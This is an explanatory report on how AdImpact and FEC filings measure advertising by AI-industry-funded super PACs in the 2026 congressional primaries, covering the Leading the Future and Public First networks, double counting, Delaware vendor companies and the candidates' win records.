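# AdImpact's figures on AI super PAC advertising in the 2026 congressional primaries

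## What does AdImpact measure, and who are the AI-linked groups?

AdImpact is a private company in Alexandria, Virginia, that tracks advertising across the United States and sells the data. Its figures were one of two public measures of what groups linked to the AI industry were spending on ads in the 2026 congressional primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidates for the House and Senate. The other measure comes from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign-finance reports.

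Most of the groups are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A group counts as AI-linked if most of its money comes from AI companies, their executives or investors, or if its main purpose is to influence AI policy. The two most important networks are Leading the Future, which wants light national rules for AI in place of separate state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Meta also finances its own PACs.

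Few people outside politics see AdImpact's database directly. Its users range from presidential campaigns to national newspapers, according to AdImpact's *Political Media Intelligence Just Got Better*, and Cook Political Report's *Battleground Issue Tracker* also uses the data. AdImpact also supplies data to the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group in Connecticut that publishes free tables of political ad spending. Most AdImpact figures on spending by AI-linked groups reached the public through those tables or news stories.

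### How AdImpact arrives at a figure

AdImpact starts tracking ordinary television ads when they are booked. Stations tell the company about new ad purchases, and its analysts check them and enter them by hand, according to AdImpact's undated *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company also collects the contracts that stations post in the public files of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator. Software converts the scanned pages to text, and staff correct the ones it flags. To price a single airing, AdImpact takes rates from those contracts and adjusts for the station, the type of advertiser, the date and the hour. Some stations post their contracts late or never, and bad scans cause errors.

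AdImpact sorts the results by race, advertiser and market. For example, Walsh, in *New York Sixteen Primary Reaches Record High in Political Ad Spending*, counted $24.8 million of advertising in a 2024 Democratic House primary. Sixty percent came from United Democracy Project, which is affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, and $2.2 million came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

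Ad spending on connected TV (CTV), which is television watched through streaming apps and devices, is harder to track because nobody has to file contracts for it. According to *CTV Integration*, an undated AdImpact brochure based on 2022 data, recognition software on a panel of about 20 million smart TVs looks for ads already in AdImpact's library of television commercials. AdImpact's CTV figures are estimates of total viewings and dollars, which it models by scaling up the panel's detections market by market. A system that searched for broadcast commercials could have missed ads made only for streaming. For Facebook and Google, AdImpact uses the platforms' own transparency reports.

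The list of media in Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) is the clearest guide to what a current AdImpact total includes. The amounts below cover House, Senate and governor's races from January 1, 2025 to June 14, 2026.

| Medium | What it includes | Ad spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Local television stations | $967 million | 43.3% |
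| CTV | Streaming devices, set-top-box streaming, smart-TV apps | $613 million | 27.4% |
| Digital | Meta, Google, Snapchat and X | $325 million | 14.5% |
| Cable | Local cable | $272 million | 12.2% |
| Other | Radio, satellite, network cable, network broadcast | $57 million | 2.6% |

More than a quarter of the money is therefore in the category where AdImpact relies most on estimates. Comparisons with 2024 also need care because "digital" then covered only Facebook and Google, according to the method note in AdImpact's *Cycle in Review 2023-2024* (2024).

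None of these lists includes mail, text messages, canvassing or the cost of producing an ad. AdImpact does not say explicitly that it excludes them, but its *Political Projection Report 2025-2026* (2026) leaves little doubt. The company forecasts $11.6 billion of political advertising for the cycle and divides the whole sum among broadcast, cable, CTV, digital, radio and satellite, with nothing left for mail or canvassing. If a group spent half its budget on mail, AdImpact's figures would miss that half.

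### Money booked and money spent

An ad reservation is airtime that a group has booked for a future date, and groups often book before they have the money. In April 2026 House Majority PAC, the main Democratic super PAC for House races, announced $272 million of reservations for the autumn. It had reported $64 million in the bank at the end of March, and Republicans called the plan fake. Roll Call's *When it comes to ad reservations, parties typically don’t play games* (2026) noted that in 2024 the group announced $186 million of reservations with $63 million in hand and ended up spending $220 million.

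In June, AdImpact put the same group's autumn reservations at $192 million. The most likely reason for the gap is that $80 million of the announced sum was for digital ads, and AdImpact counts a television buy only once a station has recorded it. A press release and an AdImpact total can differ by tens of millions of dollars without either being wrong.

Stations typically want payment about two weeks before an election. Until then, a group can usually move or cancel its airtime at little cost, although doing so too often strains its relations with the stations. When a station files a revised contract, AdImpact discards the older version. A total for "spending and reservations" published a month before a primary can therefore rise or fall before the vote, leaving news stories that quoted it out of date. Even a total with a clear cut-off date can miss a lot of advertising. The Wesleyan tables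 above stop nine days before New York's June 23 primary, and many groups advertise most in the last days of a campaign.

### What committees report to the FEC

Under federal law, an independent expenditure is spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate and is not coordinated with a campaign. The committee that spends the money must report it quickly.

Under the FEC's *48-hour reports* guidance, a PAC must file a report once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, up to and including the 20th day before the election. The FEC must receive the report within 48 hours of the ad's release. After the 20th day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, and the FEC's *24-hour reports* guidance applies until 24 hours before election day. Each further $10,000, or $1,000 in the later period, requires a new report. The PAC lists whom it paid, how much, when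 the ad came out, what the money bought and which candidate it supported or opposed. Signed contracts count towards the threshold along with payments.

These filings have three advantages over an AdImpact estimate. The amounts come from the spender, who must certify under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent. The filings are not limited to particular media, so they cover a mailer that urges a vote against someone as well as a television ad. They also identify the targeted candidate, so spending for a candidate can be separated from spending against a rival. But the reporting deadline is counted from when an ad reaches the public, so AdImpact can often detect a campaign before the FEC does. The PAC also reports the same expenditure again in its next regular filing, so adding the two sets together counts it twice.

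Some political advertising falls outside independent expenditures. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, ran ads saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ads did not tell anyone how to vote, a total of independent expenditures would leave them out, but AdImpact could record them on any medium it tracks. The FEC has a separate category, electioneering communications, for certain ads that name a candidate close to an election, and its *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* profile lists the nonprofit as a filer of that type.

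### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer and former spokesman for the crypto group Fairshake. Citation Needed, which tracks industry money in politics, describes the network as a copy of Fairshake's design, with separate committees for each party. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Leading the Future sent each of them $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second.

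The main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. The firm and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the parent group raised in the first quarter, according to filings reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

The network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, about twice the $75 million the parent had reported in federal filings by midyear. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that runs policy ads and does not have to name its donors, may account for part of the difference. It had about $50 million on hand in late August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

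In its launch press release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Moffatt and Vlasto say they judge candidates by their support for "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities.

### Public First

Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, both former members of Congress, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Of its three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy is for Democrats, Defending Our Values is for Republicans, and Public First works with both parties. Carson has said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", a promise aimed at politicians who fear being Leading the Future's next target.

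The group's priorities are public visibility into how AI companies manage risk, export controls on advanced chips, and rules for the most immediate dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also supports a national framework, but unlike Leading the Future, it wants to keep state laws unless Congress enacts something stronger.

By the end of June, the nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not have to name its donors. Super PACs do, but when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC has to name only the nonprofit, not the nonprofit's own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the arrangement for that reason. Public First Action had put about $24 million into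 its three super PACs by September 30, based on the donor lists in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on FEC filings, and in its pages on *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

### What Anthropic gave, and what its staff gave

News reports often call the whole network "Anthropic-backed", a label that doesn't distinguish company donations from personal ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given money to the nonprofit, while its chief executive and employees have personally given to a super PAC.

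On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action for public education and AI policy. The company did not mention any limit on election spending, and journalists assumed there was none. Bloomberg Government published *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) that day and *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) a week later. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* did not correct this assumption until April. Anthropic disclosed the restriction after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated that neither donation may be used "to influence the election of any candidate" at federal, state or local level.

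Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and five other Anthropic employees gave it a combined total of more than $2 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). These donations carried no such restriction. The super PAC passed nearly all of what it raised in the second quarter to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to figures in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

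The public figures do not support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, which is a stronger claim than "backed". At the end of June, Anthropic's gift made up $20 million of the $80 million that the nonprofit claimed, and Anthropic says none of that gift could pay for ads about candidates.

The restricted gifts may still have helped indirectly. Money for education lets a group save its unrestricted donations for elections. Tax rules also bar a nonprofit of this kind from making candidate politics its primary activity, and lawyers usually take "primary" to mean half its spending or more. On that reading, the more the group spends on education, the more it may spend on politics.

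### Why the primaries mattered

In most House districts, one party's candidate is almost certain to win in November, so that party's primary usually decides who goes to Congress. AdImpact's June forecast, which uses the Cook Political Report's ratings, lists 372 of the 435 House seats as "Solid" and 18 as "Toss-up".

In the same forecast, AdImpact expects $490 million of advertising across the 372 solid seats for the entire cycle. That averages about $1.3 million per seat, compared with roughly $41 million for each toss-up. A group with $2 million could therefore outspend everyone else combined in a typical safe seat, while the same amount would be a small share of the advertising in a toss-up. Both networks put millions into a safe seat in Manhattan, where they fought over the candidacy of state legislator Alex Bores.

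## How much did each network spend, and why do the counts disagree?

The Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept. AdImpact does not appear to have published a comparable total for either network or for AI-linked groups as a whole. Its public figures cover either single races or single sponsors over short periods.

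Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Defending Our Values PAC, the Republican arm of the Public First network, spent $1.65 million on advertising between May 11 and May 24. The money went to the House races in Texas's 9th and 35th districts and the Senate race in Oklahoma. The figure covers all the media that AdImpact tracks, but it is not broken down by race and ends two days before the Texas runoffs.

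That sum put the group near the bottom of the project's list of the 25 biggest advertisers. Protect Progress, which supports pro-cryptocurrency Democrats, spent $4.48 million in the same two weeks. No other committee from either AI network made the list, which ended at $1.43 million, so AdImpact must have recorded less than that for each of them. A network total built from these lists would omit every committee below the cut-off.

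### Totals from federal filings

Several organisations have added up the FEC filings. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story, uses a tally by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that researches money in politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) is a tracking website updated daily. CNBC gave a combined figure up to the end of June. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, totalled the Leading the Future network's early spending for a complaint to the FEC.

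| Source | Cut-off | What it counts | Leading the Future | Public First | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | April 30 | Independent expenditures by Think Big and American Mission | $9.1 million | – | – |
| Michigan Public, from OpenSecrets | Published June 22 | Spending on races | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | $40.1 million |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | June 22 | Independent expenditures | $26.3 million | $18.9 million | $45.2 million |
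| CNBC | End of June | AI super PACs combined | – | – | $44 million |
| Sledge | Published October 29 | Both networks, primaries only | – | – | $50.7 million |

Much of the disagreement arises because the counts end on different dates. Leading the Future's committees had reported $9.1 million of independent expenditures by the end of April and at least $23.5 million by June 22, the day before New York's primary. They therefore spent more than 60% of that money in less than eight weeks, and a total only a few days old could be millions of dollars too low. That may be why the OpenSecrets tally is about $5 million below the tracking website's. In both tallies, though, Leading the Future had spent about 40% more than Public First.

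CNBC's total is lower than the website's even though its count ends a week later, so the dates can't explain the difference. The website covers 71 candidates in 26 states and includes Meta's PACs, which work in state races, so its totals for the other two networks may also include some spending on non-congressional races.

Totals from the autumn can also mix primary and general-election spending. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and Public First $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Adding those sums to the $50.7 million spent on the primaries would give about $59 million for the cycle.

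Leading the Future spent about 60% of its money supporting or opposing Democratic candidates, and more than half of that went to opposing them. When the network's independent expenditures totaled $24.7 million, Citation Needed counted $9.3 million in support of Republicans, $7.2 million in support of Democrats, $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans.

### Money raised, moved and spent

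The largest numbers in news coverage are usually fundraising totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits at more than $180 million by late September. The donors include Anthropic, but Public First Action cannot spend Anthropic's gifts on election campaigning.

Even fundraising totals can include the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center wrote in its May complaint that a few wealthy investors had put more than $125 million into the Leading the Future network. It listed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. The parent committee's filings showed only about $75 million. FEC records can list a partnership's donation under both the firm and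 its partners, and Campaign Legal Center seems to have counted the firm's $50 million twice.

Without the duplicate, the donations come to $75.1 million. Venture capitalist Ron Conway also gave Think Big $500,000, and a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave American Mission $250,000. That brings the sum to $75.85 million, close to the $75.8 million Citation Needed counts for the three committees.

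Transfers inside a network create another risk of double counting. The parent committee, Leading the Future, had reported no independent expenditures when Campaign Legal Center filed the complaint. By the end of June it had passed $40 million to its two affiliates and, according to Axios, still held $31.5 million. The transfers paid for the affiliates' ads, so a total that included both would count the same dollars twice. The parent also spent outside the congressional races, financing American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor.

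Independent expenditures leave out some of the cost of a campaign. Think Big had spent $6.7 million by the end of April and reported $1.7 million of that, about a quarter, as operating expenses. These included roughly $600,000 each for polling and texting services. American Mission reported less than 6% of its spending as operating expenses.

Announced budgets are even less reliable. When Leading the Future released its first ads, in Texas and New York, it told CNN that they were part of a seven-figure campaign. Transformer's list of FEC payments shows about $362,000 for those two races in December 2025, and the total did not pass $1 million until late January.

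### The Gober campaign in Texas

In the Republican House primary in Texas's 10th District, the FEC's spending figure was about twice AdImpact's. American Mission supported Chris Gober, a lawyer who won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on April 1 that AdImpact estimated the group had spent about $372,000 airing one pro-Gober ad. The FEC total for Gober through late February was about $747,000.

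The four payments totaled $747,550. Transformer and the appendix to Campaign Legal Center's complaint list the same dates and amounts, and the appendix also gives the purposes that American Mission reported.

| Date | Amount | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | $235,000 | Media placement |
| December 16, 2025 | $8,525 | Media production |
| January 20, 2026 | $354,025 | Media placement and production |
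| January 21, 2026 | $150,000 | Digital placement, digital production and text messages |

The two figures differ by about $375,000. The filings show that production costs account for some of the gap, but probably very little. American Mission paid $8,525 for production in December. In March it made two payments on the same day for another Texas candidate, one for placement and one for placement and production, and the second was exactly $8,525 larger. If $8,525 was the group's usual price for producing an ad, production for Gober in January cost about the same.

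The filings also confirm spending on text messages and digital ads, which together came to at most $150,000. AdImpact does not track texts. It tracks ads on the largest digital platforms, but a figure for airing one ad might leave out separate digital ads.

Subtracting the whole $150,000 and two production bills of $8,525 still leaves about $580,000 for placement, which is $208,000 more than AdImpact's estimate. A second ad could account for the difference, since AdImpact's number is for a single ad and American Mission paid for production twice, five weeks apart. The filings do not identify individual ads, so they cannot confirm this. AdImpact may also have underestimated the cost of the airtime, especially on streaming services, where it relies on modelling.

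Mail is unlikely to explain the difference, because American Mission reported none for Gober, although other committees in the two networks paid for mailers elsewhere. Timing is also an unlikely cause, because the last payment came six weeks before the March 3 primary and Transformer's total for the finished race is still $747,550.

AdImpact's $372,000 is an estimate for one ad, while the FEC total covers everything American Mission reported spending to help Gober. The gap between them does not mean that AdImpact generally misses half of a group's spending.

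### Payments through Delaware companies

All four Gober payments went to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. By the end of April, American Mission had sent more than 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge, and Think Big had sent 96.8% to a different company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, according to Campaign Legal Center. The two companies had received more than $10.5 million in total.

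Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either one and no clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the committees reported paying them for expenses including polling, research, television ads, mail, texting, websites and bank fees.

A political committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. When it pays a company that then hires pollsters, ad makers and media buyers, its filings name only that company. The filings still give the amount and the candidate, so this practice doesn't make network totals wrong, but they don't show who did the work or what each supplier charged.

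An AdImpact estimate is harder to check when a committee pays one vendor for several services. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists a payment of $101,980.44 to Summit Ridge for "media placement / text messages" concerning Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. AdImpact would try to count the media placement but not the texts, and the filing doesn't break down the payment. If the committee had paid a texting firm directly, anyone could have subtracted the cost of the texts.

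Think Big's reports are more detailed, usually listing mail, texts and digital ads as separate payments even though Lantern received all the money. The payments in the complaint's appendix include about $318,000 for direct mail, $178,000 for texts and $195,000 for print ads. Together these made up about 14% of Think Big's independent expenditures by the end of April. None of the three is in AdImpact's list of media, so even a perfect AdImpact estimate would have missed at least that share.

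Some of the amounts also appear to include a commission. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on February 14, lists a payment of $11,111.11 for digital advertising. That is what a client would pay if $10,000 went to ads and the buyer kept 10% of the bill. Four other payments were $555,568.06 each, which is $12.50 more than a client would pay for $500,000 of ads on the same terms. Media buyers often charge a commission, and if these payments included one, part of the FEC total was for fees rather than advertising.

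Campaign Legal Center argues in its complaint that the arrangement is illegal. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its media company's subcontractors, mainly because the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center says that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test because they seem to exist only to serve Leading the Future's committees.

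It also cites cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that hid who they were really paying. In one, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid for phone-bank services through his media company because he did not want to disclose payments to a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

The law is less settled than Campaign Legal Center suggests in its complaint. In 2022, three FEC commissioners who voted to dismiss a similar complaint gave as one reason that committees must name subcontractors only if the first company they pay is merely a conduit. Under that reading, Campaign Legal Center would need to show that Summit Ridge and Lantern did little more than pass money along. Its circumstantial evidence is strong, but it acknowledges that public records do not show whether either company has employees.

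There are also innocent or at least ordinary reasons to hide a supplier's name. Consultants may want to avoid criticism for working with the AI industry, and most work for only one party, so they could lose clients by working for a network that supports both, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. But a super PAC can break the ban on coordination by sharing certain suppliers with a candidate's campaign, and outsiders can't check for this if they don't know who the suppliers are.

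The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through the two companies by October. Bot Mutiny's summary puts American Mission's share at $17.4 million and Think Big's at $21.3 million. The Think Big figure may be a mistake, because The Intercept gives the same figure for what both networks spent on Alex Bores's race.

Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment, but it had earlier told Wired that its methods were legal. In late October, the FEC did not have enough commissioners to act on complaints, so it made no ruling on whether the committees had broken the law.

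### Meta's PACs

Meta announced a larger budget than either network spent on the primaries, but the money was for state politics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into elections, its biggest political investment to date. Of its two new super PACs, Forge the Future supports Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats and began in Illinois. Meta had already set up the American Technology Excellence Project for state races nationwide and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California for races in its home state.

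Counts from the primary season include only a small part of the $65 million. A Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, including races for comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts all of Meta's spending at $1.9 million through June 22, about 3% of the announced sum. If both figures are right, less than $700,000 went to Illinois and all other states combined. The real amount could be higher, because state committees report to separate agencies with different rules and deadlines.

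None of the money from Meta's PACs appears to have reached a congressional primary. The Texas Tribune attributed all AI-linked super PAC spending in the state's congressional races through mid-March to American Mission and two Public First committees. Transformer's list of payments in House and Senate races runs through March 31, after Texas and Illinois had held their primaries, and has no entry for a Meta PAC. Meta's PACs therefore do not belong in a total for the congressional primaries, and leaving them out reduces the tracking website's headline figure from $47.1 million to $45.2 million.

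## Which primaries did they enter outside New York, and who won?

Outside New York, nearly every candidate the two AI networks backed in a primary won. By early July, Leading the Future had one clear failure, former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, and Public First had none. The networks spent much less on each of these contests than on the Manhattan one. According to Sledge, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, which leaves about $29 million for everyone else.

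The table lists the main contests decided by the end of June. Most of the amounts are independent expenditures from FEC filings, as compiled in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, The Texas Tribune and three pages of the tracker Citation Needed (*Public First*, *Georgia* and *Recent expenditures*). The figures for Laurie Buckhout, Jackson and Melissa Bean come from NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, which doesn't explain how it got them. A runoff is a second vote between the top two candidates, which some states hold when nobody wins a majority.

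| Race | Candidate | Group | Amount | Source of amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | American Mission | $511,000 | FEC | Won |
| Texas 10th | Chris Gober (R) | American Mission | $748,000 | FEC (AdImpact: $372,000 for one ad) | Won |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell (R) | American Mission | $579,000 | FEC | Won runoff, 66–34 |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough (R) | American Mission | $130,000 | FEC | Won after runoff opponent withdrew |
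| Texas 9th | Alex Mealer (R) | Defending Our Values | $708,000, including $98,000 against her opponent | FEC | Won runoff, 69–31 |
| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Defending Our Values | $1.49 million | FEC | Won runoff, 58–42 |
| Texas 33rd | Colin Allred (D) | Jobs and Democracy | $400,000 | FEC | Won runoff, 55–45 |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | American Mission | $500,000 | News report | Won |
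| North Carolina 4th | Valerie Foushee (D) | Jobs and Democracy | $1.6 million | FEC | Won |
| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Think Big | Over $1 million | News report | Lost |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | Think Big | Over $1 million | News report | Won |
| Georgia 1st | Jim Kingston (R) | American Mission | $960,000 | FEC | Won without a runoff |
| Georgia 10th | Houston Gaines (R) | American Mission | $262,000 | FEC | Won without a runoff |
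| Georgia 11th | John Cowan (R) | Defending Our Values | $502,000 | FEC | Won runoff |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission | $877,000 | FEC | Won by 30 points |
| Ohio 7th | Brian Poindexter (D) | Jobs and Democracy | $570,000 | FEC | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Bob Brooks (D) | Jobs and Democracy | $263,000 | FEC | Won with 42% |
| Oregon 4th | Val Hoyle (D) | Think Big | $292,000 | FEC | Won with 78% |
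| New Jersey 8th | Rob Menendez (D) | Think Big | $662,000 | FEC | Won |
| Utah 1st | Ben McAdams (D) | Think Big | $1.13 million | FEC | Won |
| Utah 3rd | Celeste Maloy (R) | Defending Our Values | $999,000 | FEC | Won |
| Kentucky Senate | Andy Barr (R) | American Mission | $676,000 | FEC | Won, 64–28 |
| Louisiana Senate | Julia Letlow (R) | American Mission | $667,000 | FEC | Won runoff, 57–43 |
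| Alabama Senate | Barry Moore (R) | American Mission | $330,000 | FEC | Won runoff |
| Oklahoma Senate | Kevin Hern (R) | Defending Our Values; American Mission | $808,000; $221,000 | FEC | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values | $251,000 | FEC | Won |

Several of the June results come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), published on July 9. It counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won, two had not yet had their primaries, and one, Jackson, had lost. Public First had entered 11 races and lost only the one in which it backed Bores.

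Chris McGowan, a Republican in Iowa's 4th District, is missing from the table because the tracking website had logged no spending report for him by June 22. In April, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for McGowan, Kingston and Flint together, according to Fox News. If McGowan was one of CNBC's 28, he won, because Iowa held its primary on June 2.

The two networks nearly opposed each other in Jackson's Illinois race. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $1 million of spending against him, then amended every item to zero on March 7.

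Some larger sums went to later primaries. In June, American Mission paid $564,000 for ads supporting Amanda McKinney in Washington's 4th District and $616,000 for media and texts supporting Thomas James (Jay) Feely in Arizona's 1st. The Arizona spending was small by comparison with the $7.6 million of advertising that AdImpact counted in the race between June 15 and August 9, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

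In Florida's 25th District, Defending Our Values spent $857,000 for Scott Singer and $740,000 against his fellow Republican Daniel Franzese. The $1.6 million total is large compared with the $2.8 million AdImpact recorded from all advertisers there in the same eight weeks, although AdImpact's count stopped nine days before the primary. The spending lists don't include election results, so the win records below stop at the end of June.

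### What the ads said

NBC News reported that the first ads, in Texas and North Carolina, didn't mention AI. American Mission ran biographical ads for Buckhout and Gober. The Gober ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to mentioning AI with a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". In Illinois, Think Big praised Jackson and Bean for voting for the Affordable Care Act as members of Congress more than a decade earlier.

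The same donors could therefore pay for opposite messages about the president. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Her examples come from Google's public archive of political ads, with searches limited to videos from January 1 to October 23. In Utah, Think Big told Democratic voters that McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its sister committee promoted Gober to Texas Republicans as a MAGA warrior. Public First's committees did much the same with De La Cruz and Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

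The AI super PACs' ads resembled other campaign ads that year. Wesleyan's researchers coded the issues in the television ads AdImpact collected through August 2. In House races, 40% of pro-Republican airings mentioned immigration, while 36% of pro-Democratic airings mentioned the cost of living and 35% mentioned health care. AI was not among the 15 most common issues for either party.

The Texas Tribune links the absence of AI from the ads to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres nearby. That would explain Leading the Future's choice better than Public First's, since a group calling for safeguards has less to fear from sceptical voters. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, gave NBC News the simpler reason that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". Either way, a win after such ads is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

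### Foushee against Allam

In North Carolina's 4th District, the super PAC money became an issue even though the ads didn't mention AI. Valerie Foushee, the incumbent, had served on a bipartisan House task force on AI. Her challenger, Durham County Commissioner Nida Allam, was running to her left, and people in the district were arguing over a proposed data centre. Foushee said she didn't personally support the project but trusted local officials to decide. Allam wanted a moratorium on data centres.

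Jobs and Democracy PAC put more than $1.6 million behind Foushee in the final weeks. Its ad presented her as a progressive who would stand up to immigration raids and to Trump. Allam attacked Foushee for having the support of an AI-linked group, and Justice Democrats, a progressive organisation supporting Allam, made the same criticism in a digital ad.

Public First wants stricter rules for AI companies, and Leading the Future stayed out of the race. The difference between the two groups hardly mattered to Allam's campaign, because the money still came from people in the AI industry. Transformer reports that Foushee won. Her win shows that a candidate could win despite that criticism, but not whether she needed the $1.6 million to do so, since she also had the usual advantages of an incumbent.

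Other Democrats doubted that such attacks work. Congressman Marc Veasey of Texas said candidates like to campaign against this kind of spending but few voters care, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*.

### Montana's 1st District

Al Olszewski lost the Republican primary in Montana's 1st District to Aaron Flint by 30 points, and he blamed the money. He told Wieder in *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times story, that there was "no way as a grassroots person that I could compete".

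American Mission reported its first spending on Flint, $429,000, on April 23. By May 18 it had spent another $126,000 on three rounds of mailers, which AdImpact would not count. A week later, eight days before the vote, its total was $877,000.

But Trump had endorsed Flint before any of that spending appeared in the filings. To turn a tie into a 30-point win, the ads would have had to move 15 of every 100 voters from Olszewski to Flint. Advertising on that scale can matter in a House primary, particularly against an opponent with little money, but it is hard to believe that ads and mail alone moved that many voters. Flint would probably have won without them, though by a smaller margin.

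### What the win records prove

In the table, 16 of the 17 candidates Leading the Future backed won: all 12 Republicans and four of the five Democrats. All ten of Public First's candidates won, or ten of 11 if Bores is included. Hern's win in Oklahoma counts for both networks, so it doesn't show which side's AI policy did better.

Leading the Future described the early results as its own success. After the March 3 primaries, its spokesman Jesse Hunt said it was "proud to back three successful candidates", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). A month later, its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had let the group expand.

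Many of those candidates were likely to win without help. Trump had endorsed at least six of the 12 Republicans: Steinmann, Gaines, Flint, Barr, Hern and Letlow. Hern was already the frontrunner when Leading the Future announced its support, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. In Louisiana, Letlow beat a better-funded rival. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) found that Trump's endorsement outweighed money in that race and two other Republican contests. Sell had won 40% of the first-round vote, more than double anyone else's share, before American Mission spent any money on him.

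On the Democratic side, Think Big backed incumbents such as Hoyle and Menendez. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the group endorsed them along with Ritchie Torres, a New York incumbent, and that all three had called for AI regulation. Public First also backed incumbents Foushee, Maloy and Ricketts.

Leading the Future's record is weak evidence that its ads work, because a group that picks favourites can expect a similar record even if its ads have no effect. If each of its 17 candidates had a 90% chance of winning without its money, and the races were independent, the chance of 16 or more wins would be 48%. With an 80% chance each, it would be 12%.

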